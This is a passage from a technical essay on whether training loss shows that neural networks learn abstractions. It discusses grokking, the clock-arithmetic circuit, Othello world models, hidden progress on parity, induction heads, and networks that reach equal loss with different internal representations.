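But the original task did not require Newton's law. As Vafa and colleagues point out, Kepler could predict orbits almost perfectly from geometric rules, such as that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Their simulation also left out the pull of the planets on one another, which would have disturbed the ellipses. And the formula for the force on a planet includes the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to accelerate. The positions therefore contained very little information about that mass.

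*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that a transformer can learn a Newtonian model of orbits after three changes to the way it learns. The result depended on how much of the past the network could see. With a long history it learned a model like Kepler's, and with a short one it learned a model like Newton's. A standard approximation suggests why:

x(t+1) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t−1) + a Δt²

Here x is the planet's position, a is its acceleration and Δt is the time between observations. A network given hundreds of past positions can fit an ellipse to them and read off the next point. A network given only the last few can't do this, so it must learn the law of gravity to get the acceleration it needs for an accurate prediction.

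### Othello: a board or a bag of rules

Experiments with the board game Othello provide some of the best evidence that a network can learn more than surface patterns by predicting sequences. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flipping each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its input never included the board, but a probe could recover the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they changed the activity that encoded a square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This supports the strongest of the three claims about abstractions, that the network uses what it encodes.

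The choice of training games greatly affected how networks did on the stricter tests. Vafa and colleagues compared two of these networks, one trained on synthetic games and the other on championship games, which had similar results on the earlier tests of legal moves and the board probe. The synthetic-game network did well on the stricter tests, but the championship network usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the championship network failed immediately, while the other kept playing almost perfect games.

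The loss again helps to explain the difference. Suppose a player chooses at random among ten legal moves, and a network gives an eleventh, illegal move the same probability as the others. Its loss on that turn is higher by ln(11/10), or 0.095 nats, so training strongly favours learning exactly which moves are legal. Tournament players avoid most legal moves because they are bad. A network that predicts tournament games can therefore give a terrible move a very low probability without representing whether it is legal, and its loss will be almost no higher.

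The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues found less support for an internal board. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, and the top prediction for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. They then gave boards random labels of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned each network on a small sample to predict the labels. A network that relied on the board should predict the same label for two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The transformer did so 70% of the time, no more often than a transformer with no previous training on Othello (71%). When they fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. They concluded that networks often recover just enough of the board to work out the next legal moves.

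Two studies from 2024 examined the internal computations that networks use for Othello and arithmetic. Both found what they called a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules instead of one coherent model. In Othello, each rule might give the state of one square after a certain pattern of moves.

This is compatible with the evidence that the network uses a board. The network could fill in the squares with hundreds of narrow rules and then use the resulting board to predict legal moves. Whether that counts as a world model depends on whether the term means the encoded board or a general method for updating it. Freeborn uses "fractured understanding" for an intermediate case, in which a network has learned real regularities but its competence is split into fragments that are each reliable only locally. Such a network would make mistakes in unusual positions, but these would barely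 affect its loss if the positions are rare in the training games.

A transformer doesn't strictly need the full board, because it can go back to the list of moves, as it can with parity. The intervention results show that a network can still learn to use a board.

### Inconsistent answers to easy questions

In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues found plenty of inconsistency in large language models, even though these models learn from far more varied data than taxi routes or Othello games, which should leave less room for shortcuts. The researchers gave several models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time.

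Models have improved greatly since then, but they are still inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model that answers only some of a family correctly may be relying on a shortcut rather than a general method.

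The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variations, the average fell to 85.8%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. All five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could evidently do the tasks.

Occasional slips explain part of the fall and could explain much of it, even if the model used the same sound method every time. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes independently would answer all four questions in a family correctly only 88.5% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once, so models fail more often on the exam than on easy questions in general.

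Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. One possible explanation is that training rarely requires a model to extract visual details. A caption for a picture of a breakfast table can be accurate without saying how many of the mugs are steaming, so a model could predict most captions well without counting objects. The exam doesn't test this explanation or measure loss. Frontier models made significant progress on these questions in the six months before the exam's release, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

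## Learning that the loss does not show as it happens

A network that has memorised its training data can still learn the abstraction later if training continues. The training loss does not reliably show when this happens, because it can be near zero before the network learns the abstraction and stay flat while the network learns it.

### Grokking

The best-studied example is clock arithmetic. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. This is called addition modulo 12, and it works the same way with any other whole number in place of 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of such sums and of other operations, and kept some entries out of training as held-out data. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 6 comes after 5.

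In their best-known run, they trained the network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. Its held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. A researcher who stopped training when the held-out loss began to rise would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

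Power and colleagues called this late generalisation grokking. The delay is longest when the training data are barely sufficient. When the network had 25–30% of the entries in one table, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, the two curves stayed closer together. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

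### How one network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network had learned when it grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network represented each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and added numbers by adding their angles.

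An ordinary clock shows how this works for 9 + 5. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°.

1. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5.
2. It multiplies and combines them using two school identities. The cosine of the total angle is cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5, and the sine is sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.87. These belong to an angle of 60°, which is two o'clock.
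3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60°. The answer 2 gets the highest score, which is 1.

But 1 and 3 each score 0.87, which is nearly as high. The network widens the gap by using several hands that turn at different speeds. Suppose the clock has another hand that moves 150° for every hour, and the network adds the scores from both hands.

| Answer to 9 + 5 | 30° hand | 150° hand | Total |
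|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five hands, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The hand for frequency k turns 2πk/113 radians for each unit. If all five hands counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it would each score about −2.

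Scores of this form account for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. In ablation tests, removing everything except the five frequencies from the outputs lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the sines and cosines from the activity of the network's neurons raised the loss to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. This network therefore both encodes and uses the angles, although other networks learn to add with different circuits.

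### Two losses that follow the circuit

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the frequencies, they could look for the circuit in copies of the network saved throughout training, using two new measures. The restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in the outputs, so it measures how well the circuit does alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when they remove only those frequencies, so it measures how well the network does without the circuit.

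| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls to near zero | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Flat | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The ordinary losses barely moved for 8,000 epochs while the network was replacing one way of getting the training answers with another. The rising excluded loss shows that the network's answers on the training pairs depended more and more on the circuit.

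Held-out loss can stay high after the circuit has formed because the network adds the circuit's scores to those from memorisation. Suppose that on some held-out pair the circuit scores the right answer 10 higher than every other answer, while the remaining memorisation adds 13 to the score of one wrong answer. The loss on that pair is 3.05 nats. If the 13 shrinks to 7, the loss drops to 0.05, although the circuit has not changed.

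The shrinking comes from weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the circuit does so with smaller parameters, so weight decay favours it. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. This matters for the argument that training forces a network to learn an abstraction. Once these networks had memorised the training pairs, they had almost no training loss left to remove, so the pressure to learn the rule came mainly from the penalty on large parameters.

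Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step run had none. One proposal is that instabilities in the optimizer have a similar effect. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the delay to how much larger the parameters are after memorising than after generalising. By the paper's measure, a network's parameters after memorising were about 2.5 times as large for multiplication modulo 97 as for addition, and the delay was 3.5 times as long.

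Traces of the rule may be present even earlier than the restricted loss suggests. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied simpler networks, without attention, that had trained on very noisy labels and never generalised. They got only 0.40% of answers right. The researchers read off the position of each neuron's wave and used these positions to build an idealised network, which got 95.8% right. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. But the researchers also built their own knowledge of the algorithm's form into the idealised network, and this accounts for some of its accuracy.

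### Looking for hidden bits

Grokking needs a limited training set. When Nanda and colleagues used enough data, training loss and held-out loss fell together. But learning can be just as hard to see in the loss when every example is new and the network has nothing to memorise.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the parity of k of the bits in random n-bit strings, without indicating which k. In most cases the networks did no better than guessing for a long time and then improved rapidly to 100% accuracy.

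The loss stays flat because finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't lower it, as with the parity of a whole string. If three bits out of 50 matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and a network that has found two of the three bits predicts no better than one that has found none.

Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and found none that succeeded almost at once. If gradient descent were searching at random for the right trio, some runs would have done so, since a random guess is as likely to be right at the start as later. The time a network took also depended mostly on its starting parameters and much less on which random examples came up in training.

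During the flat stretch, a small bias builds up in the parameters. In a simple example, the input is five bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them, which is XOR in this notation. One neuron adds up all five bits with equal weights and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. In a simple version of training that rewards agreement with the label, the slope for each weight depends on the correlation between the label times that bit and the majority of the five bits.

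- For a bit that matters, the label times the bit is just the other bit that matters, because a bit times itself is 1. A single bit has a correlation of 0.375 with the majority.
- For a bit that doesn't matter, the label times the bit is a product of three different bits. This has a correlation of −0.125 with the majority.

The first step of training therefore moves the two relevant weights three times as far as the others, and in the opposite direction. This neuron can't compute XOR by itself, but its weights now distinguish the relevant bits from the others, which the rest of the network can use. Barak and colleagues found that the parameters' distance from their starting values grew steadily while the loss was flat.

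The bias gets much weaker in harder problems. When the answer depends on k bits among n, the bias is roughly n to the power −(k − 1)/2, which is around one in a thousand for four bits among 100. It takes about a million examples to tell an average that small from chance. Yet a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the bits, because there are 3.9 million possible sets of four and each example rules out about half of those that remain.

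When some of the labels are wrong, gradient descent needs a number of computational steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, whatever the network's design. Barak and colleagues' networks needed close to that minimum. Even when a task strictly requires parity, training may therefore stop long before a network learns it. Barak and colleagues also prove that a simplified network reading long strings spends almost all of its training time with an error rate above 49%. Its loss would look almost the same shortly before it learns parity as at the start of training.

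Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found something similar in a small transformer trained to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. A transformer moves information between positions through attention heads, which control how much is taken from each earlier position. While the loss was nearly flat, the attention shifted gradually towards the two numbers that each answer needed. To test whether this gradual shift was prolonging the flat stretch, Gopalani and Hu changed the attention on the correct positions from the start of training. Multiplying it by 10 shortened the flat stretch, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. Supplying the trained attention weights removed the flat stretch altogether, but supplying other trained parts of the network did not.

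### Drops that mark a new mechanism

Sometimes a new mechanism does show up in the average loss. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers and found a small bump in the loss curve between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. After the bump, the models were much better at using earlier text. The loss on the 500th token of a passage went from less than 0.15 nats below the loss on the 50th to about 0.4 nats below it.

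The mechanism that appeared in this window is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has occurred before. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a story, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, the previous token. The induction head looks for a position where that record matches the current token and copies the token there. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones. It can also raise the loss on particular words. At the first mention of Mrs Potter, the models did worse after the bump than before it because they gave more probability to "Dursley".

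The formation of induction heads shows in the loss curve because text repeats itself so much. Most abilities help predict far fewer tokens, and Olsson and colleagues remark that even learning arithmetic would make only a microscopic change to the curve.

Olsson and colleagues ran two further tests, because the heads and the bump appearing together doesn't prove that one caused the other. Single-layer models normally have no bump and no induction heads, because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. In the first test, the researchers changed the design so that one head could do the whole job. Single-layer models then improved at using earlier text, and deeper models improved sooner than usual. In the second, they removed individual heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the advantage from earlier text.

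The evidence for large models is only correlational. Some of these models had just 15 saved copies from training, so the timing of changes is imprecise. The bump in the loss curve might also mark the point where models learn to combine layers in general. In that case, induction heads would be one of several results.

A smaller experiment shows how much the loss can fall before such a mechanism exists. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a transformer on a task with five possible labels. Each context contained two of them, and the model had to copy the correct one. It first learned to choose at random between the two labels in the context. Guessing among five labels gives a loss of 1.61 nats and guessing between two gives 0.69, so this strategy removes more than half of the loss. Induction heads formed only after this, and the loss dropped suddenly to near zero.

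### One drop, two changes

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a steep fall in BERT's loss at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps in each of three runs. The fall combined two changes. First, some attention heads abruptly began to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This change levelled off while the loss was still falling. Later, the model became much better at preferring a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one.

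To test whether the heads mattered, Chen and colleagues penalized attention between grammatically related words during training. The heads did not form, and the model never gained the more complex grammatical abilities. So the drop in loss did mark something that the later abilities needed. This evidence is slightly weaker than if they had removed only the heads, because the penalty could also have interfered with other useful uses of attention.

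With the penalty, the loss still dropped suddenly, at about 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues think the model was learning some other strategy, which normally competes with the grammatical heads. Sudden drops in loss can therefore come from different mechanisms in different models. Blocking the grammatical heads for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at 100,000 steps than normal training did, though the benefit was no longer significant after longer training.

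### Small drops inside a smooth curve

Most of a language model's loss curve has no visible sudden drops. Under the quantization model, a smooth curve could be the sum of many sudden gains, but the evidence for this from language models was weak. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since provided much more evidence, from over 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens.

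Wang and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens in fixed passages. A typical token's loss stayed high, fell over a fairly short period, and then levelled off. It fell at a similar time in runs with different seeds, and the shape of the fall was much the same for tokens learned early and late. The distribution of these times was enough to closely reproduce the rate at which the average loss fell. When they used the times to choose training texts that a model was about to learn from, its held-out loss fell 11% faster.

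However, they fitted each token's loss with a curve that has only one main fall, so the method would tend to miss a token that improved in several stages. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) show why this matters in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, where they trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers, which requires carrying a 1 when a column adds up to more than 9. When they grouped the answer digits by how their losses fell, the groups matched the digits' positions, but at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry.

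Kangaslahti and colleagues then split each change in loss by the direction in which the parameters had moved. When they grouped the digits by how the loss changed along single directions, 97% of the digits in one group involved a carry. More than a third of the new groups improved suddenly after the ordinary loss had flattened out, compared with none of the old ones. The loss on individual tokens can therefore hide a new skill, just as the overall average can. The method requires a lot of computation, and they have used it only on models of up to 40 million parameters.

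### Encoded before it is expressed

The last part of a language model, called the readout, turns the model's internal activity into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The readout also has to be learned. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that it can lag behind the rest of the model.

The experiment used sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are". In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, by training step 512, a linear probe could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly. At the same step, the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was no better than chance. Readouts taken from other points partway through training did no better when applied to the same internal activity.

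The readout's lag also raises the loss on ordinary text. When He and colleagues applied a smaller Pythia model's readout from step 1,000 to its internal activity at step 256, the loss fell by 1.50 nats. The same swap at step 512 lowered it by only 0.15 nats. In the Pythia models, the readout changes most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training.

To see whether the lag depends on how fast the readout learns, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in the size of the readout's steps. Early in training, the model with steps four times the normal size had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the normal model, and a smaller gap between what probes could find and what the model's outputs expressed. By the end, all the models' losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. A large difference in early loss between two models may therefore mean only that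 one model's readout learns faster. They trained each model only once. The readout made up 42% of each small model's parameters, compared with about 10% in a billion-parameter model, so the effect may be weaker in larger models.

Many of the dates researchers give for when models gain new abilities fall in this early period. He et al. point out that the induction bump in large models comes 1–2% of the way through training, close to the window when the readout changes. But Olsson et al. also identified induction heads by where they attend, which doesn't depend on the readout. Dates based only on a model's answers are more doubtful.

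### What a date on the loss curve can prove

The level of the loss supports a firmer conclusion than the timing of its fall. Once held-out loss drops below the lowest value that a network of that kind could reach without an abstraction, the network must have learned that abstraction, but it could have done so at any earlier point in training.

For addition modulo 113, the held-out loss must fall below 3.3 nats, not just below the 4.73 nats of pure guessing, to show that a network has learned more than memorised answers and the fact that a + b equals b + a. A network that had memorised 30% of the table and learned that fact could answer about 30% of the held-out pairs, giving it an average loss of 3.3 nats. Nanda and colleagues' network ended with a held-out loss of less than a millionth of a nat, so it had clearly learned much more than that. But its loss fell below 3.3 nats only during cleanup,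 thousands of epochs after the circuit had begun to form.

When researchers write the data themselves, they can sometimes calculate such levels for every stage of learning, which nobody can do for English. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, a study from November 2026, trained transformers on sentences generated from hidden trees, much like the trees that linguists draw. The loss on the last token fell in clear steps. The researchers estimated the loss of a network that could not yet tell two kinds of branching apart, and used probes to confirm that each later step came with a representation of another hidden part of the tree. Because the theory and the probes agree, the steps in this case show what the network was learning and when.

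Without such a calculation, a drop in the loss shows only that the network's predictions changed on enough examples to move the average. It doesn't identify the mechanism, as the drop in BERT under the penalty illustrates. To connect a drop to a mechanism, researchers need to change when the mechanism forms and check whether the timing of the drop changes too. A flat curve is even weaker evidence, because the loss can stay flat whether the network is progressing steadily or not at all.

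No one can yet predict from these hidden measures when a drop will come, either. Nanda and colleagues could define theirs only after they had reverse-engineered the trained network. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) favours more general measures, such as the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how complex a network's solution is. A simpler option is to test for specific skills throughout training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found that models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters acquired skills in much the same order, even across different model families and training data. A developer could use that order to check whether a new model is ahead of or behind schedule.

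## Different internal solutions with the same loss

Networks with the same loss can arrive at their predictions in different ways, some of which may not involve the abstraction in question. The argument's third premise, that whatever removes the extra loss is that abstraction, may therefore be false. How much the networks can differ internally depends on whether they have exactly the same outputs, nearly the same outputs, or only the same average loss.

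### When equal outputs fix the representation

Most language models and many image classifiers compute the probabilities of possible answers in the same way. The last layer turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), called its embedding. Each possible answer y, such as a token or a category, has its own list of M numbers, g(y). The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score for that answer, f(x)·g(y). It then raises e to each score and divides each result by the total to get the answer's probability.

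Suppose two networks of this kind have embeddings of the same length and give exactly the same probabilities for every input. In each network,

ln[p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

for any two answers y and y₀. The left side is the same in both networks, so each choice of y gives an equation that links their embeddings. M independent equations are enough to calculate one network's embedding from the other's, and the calculation is the same for every input. The two sets of embeddings therefore differ only by an invertible linear map, which can rotate, stretch or skew them but can't lose information. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, explain this result, which others had proved earlier. It requires the embeddings and the answers' lists to vary in all M directions. Language models can easily meet this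 condition because they have far more tokens than embedding dimensions.

A linear probe that works on one of these networks will also work on the other once the probe's weights are adjusted. This gives the third premise some support. Networks that reach the loss floor exactly must all give the true probabilities on the data, so their final embeddings must encode the same information in the same linear form. The result doesn't cover earlier layers, where the networks could do quite different calculations.

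### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Trained networks get close to the lowest possible loss at best, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks can both be close to it and still have different internal representations. For example, a network with two-dimensional embeddings might sort photographs into categories arranged around a circle, with cats next to dogs and lorries next to ships. A second network uses the same circle in a different order, with cats next to lorries, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. If both networks scale up the numbers in their lists g(y), they become more certain of the nearest category. Their probabilities become almost identical, while the arrangements stay as different as before.

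Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair. They measured the similarity between the two representations by their mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one is an invertible linear transformation of the other and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Length of the lists g(y) | Divergence between outputs (nats) | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
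| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Networks with the same loss can have different internal solutions because the loss hardly depends on how a network divides probability among very unlikely answers. Suppose two networks both give "cat" a probability of 0.9998 for a photograph of a cat. One gives 0.00019 to "dog" and 0.00001 to "lorry", and the other does the reverse. Both have a loss of 0.0002 nats on the photograph, and the divergence between their predictions is only 0.0005 nats. But the ratio of "dog" to "lorry" is 19 to 1 in the first network and 1 to 19 in the second, and these ratios determine where each network places the cat relative to the other categories.

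Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained real classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR10. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The two networks had held-out losses of 1.19 and 1.18 nats and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55, but the divergence between their outputs was about 1.1 nats. When the loss is well above the floor, networks with equal average loss can be wrong about different photographs, so their outputs need not be similar.

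A stricter kind of closeness does guarantee similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the scores instead of the probabilities, so that a difference on an unlikely answer counts as much as one on a likely answer. They prove that if the average squared distance between two networks' scores is small enough, their embeddings must be close to linearly related. A small divergence also limits this distance, but only weakly:

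squared distance ≤ (4 ln(τ)² / τ) × divergence

Here τ is the lowest probability that either network gives to any answer. If τ is 0.001, a divergence of 0.001 nats guarantees only that the squared distance is at most 191. With ten categories, two networks that always chose different answers with 99.1% confidence would have a squared distance of only 95, so the bound does not rule out even this much disagreement. The bound is even weaker for language models, which give most tokens far lower probabilities.

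The difference matters in distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher, because the student can imitate the teacher's answers well without acquiring a concept that the teacher encodes. On a simple artificial task, students that matched the teacher's probabilities and students that matched its scores all reached 99.9% accuracy, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the first group and 0.999 for the second. Another experiment, on pictures of birds, tested whether a linear probe could recover an attribute, such as crest colour, that the teacher had learned to encode. For students that matched probabilities, the probe did only slightly better than guessing among 33 options. For the best students that matched scores, it came within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the teacher, although these students were worse at the main task, classifying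 the birds.

### Inputs that the loss does not cover

Even a network with the lowest possible loss can behave in any way on inputs that never occur in the data. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry et al., 2024) illustrates this with strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. These strings follow two rules. They contain equal numbers of a's and b's, and an a never follows a b. To predict where a string ends, a network has to keep track of how many b's are still missing.

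The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability in the data. A network that had learned to match the numbers as a separate rule might complete it as "abaabb". A transformer completed such prompts with matching numbers 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more versions with an extra term in the loss, one with helpful examples of such prompts and one with misleading examples. All three versions reached the same minimal held-out loss but differed widely in how often they followed the first rule. Since the original loss doesn't distinguish between them, the researchers attribute the 43.7% to other tendencies of the network and its training.

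They also prove a version for inputs that are possible but very rare. Many language models can work out a task from a few examples in the prompt. An ideal predictor of text generated by a mixture of hidden-state processes also has this ability. But another predictor, whose divergence from the ideal one is arbitrarily small, gives the wrong answer to such prompts. Any particular long prompt is so improbable that changing the answer hardly affects the average loss. A model can therefore lack an ability even when its loss is extremely close to the minimum.

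### The same optimal loss, different transfer

Liu and colleagues' experiments with artificial datasets show how much networks can differ on inputs that *do* occur in the data. They knew the lowest achievable loss on each dataset, so they could compare networks that were at or near it. In tasks A and B, a linear probe has to recover grammatical symbols at different positions in a sentence's tree.

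| Predictor | Loss (nats) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer with adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 (the floor) | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial training added a second objective designed to make the representations less useful for the grammatical tasks while keeping the loss low. The resulting transformer, with 235 million parameters, did worse on task B than an ordinary one with 9 million.

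The lookup table represents a sentence by the correct probabilities for the token at each position. It has the lowest possible loss and the worst results. The researchers calculated its probabilities from the grammar instead of training a network to produce them. A transformer could contain such a table if it were large enough, but one of ordinary size would run out of room, as with the parity of long strings. So the table doesn't refute an inference about networks of ordinary size. (The theorem about equal outputs doesn't apply to it either, because its representation is the probabilities themselves and not an embedding that produces scores.)

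The two transformers are better evidence against the premise because they have the same design and their losses differ by 0.002 nats. The adversarial one still retains the grammar, though, since a simple classifier recovers the symbol in task A 83% of the time. For networks of this kind, a near-optimal loss seems to be weaker evidence of how easily something else can use the grammatical structure than of whether the structure is present.

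Liu and colleagues also found that networks with the same loss can differ in usefulness without being sabotaged. Further training kept raising accuracy on the grammatical tasks after the loss had stopped improving. Larger networks were also more accurate than smaller ones with the same loss, by 6.9 percentage points on the random-grammar data and 2.0 points on text from another language model.

### Why training prefers some solutions to others

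If these networks have the same loss, something else in training must favour the better ones. Liu and colleagues propose flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to its parameters hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvature along every parameter. If each parameter of a network at a minimum moves by a small random amount with variance σ², the loss rises by about σ²/2 times the trace.

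On a third grammatical task, the ordinary transformer had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

Gradient descent can drift towards flat solutions even after the loss has reached its floor. Real batches always contain some outcomes the network can't predict with certainty, so each batch still pushes the parameters in some direction. These pushes average out to zero, but they are larger in directions where the loss curves more steeply. Liu and colleagues prove that, when the steps are very small, this moves the network slowly along the set of optimal solutions towards flatter ones, with a lower trace. A large network can copy any small one without changing its predictions, so its flattest solution is at least as flat. On the random-grammar data, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the networks grew, and accuracy rose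 from 40.4% to 50.5%.

Liu and colleagues also analysed a task where the flattest solution is the intended abstraction. The data are strings with equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the network has to fill in one hidden bracket. One solution, which they prove is the flattest, counts the visible brackets of each kind and supplies whichever is short by one. Another passes the string through many random features and combines them to produce the right answer, which amounts to memorising. Both predict the hidden bracket, but only the counting solution also measures the imbalance in strings with unequal numbers of left and right brackets.

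The evidence for a general link between flatness and useful representations is weaker. The proof covers only a one-layer transformer on this bracket task, and the other experiments show only a correlation. The theorem about drift assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used a variant of Adam. Still, the results suggest why networks often learn more than their loss requires. The way a network is trained affects which of several solutions with the same loss it learns, as in grokking, where weight decay favours the general rule once the training loss is near zero.

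### Two ways to add on a clock

Addition modulo a number has become the main test of whether networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed represents numbers as angles on a clock and adds the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in architecture leads to what appears to be a different algorithm. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can multiply quantities together, and others had fixed, uniform attention, which can only sum values across positions.

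Both kinds of network place the numbers on circles. According to Zhong and colleagues, the ordinary ones add the angles, and the others take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1 o'clock, and the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the opposite direction, towards 7 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and every other pair that does so also has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. The network can get the answer by finding which line is nearest to the midpoint.

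Unlike the clock method, the pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre, where all the lines meet. For example, 10 + 4 gives 2 and 7 + 1 gives 8, but both pairs have the same midpoint. In general, the pizza method's score for an answer is the clock method's score multiplied by |cos(half the angle between the two numbers)|. This factor is 1 when the numbers are equal, 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for opposite numbers.

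The networks with uniform attention show this pattern. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of the answers right with only one circle and 91.4% with its three main circles. Different circles put different pairs of numbers opposite each other, so one circle can handle pairs that another fails on. Some networks combined several methods, and others didn't use circles at all.

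### One algorithm or two?

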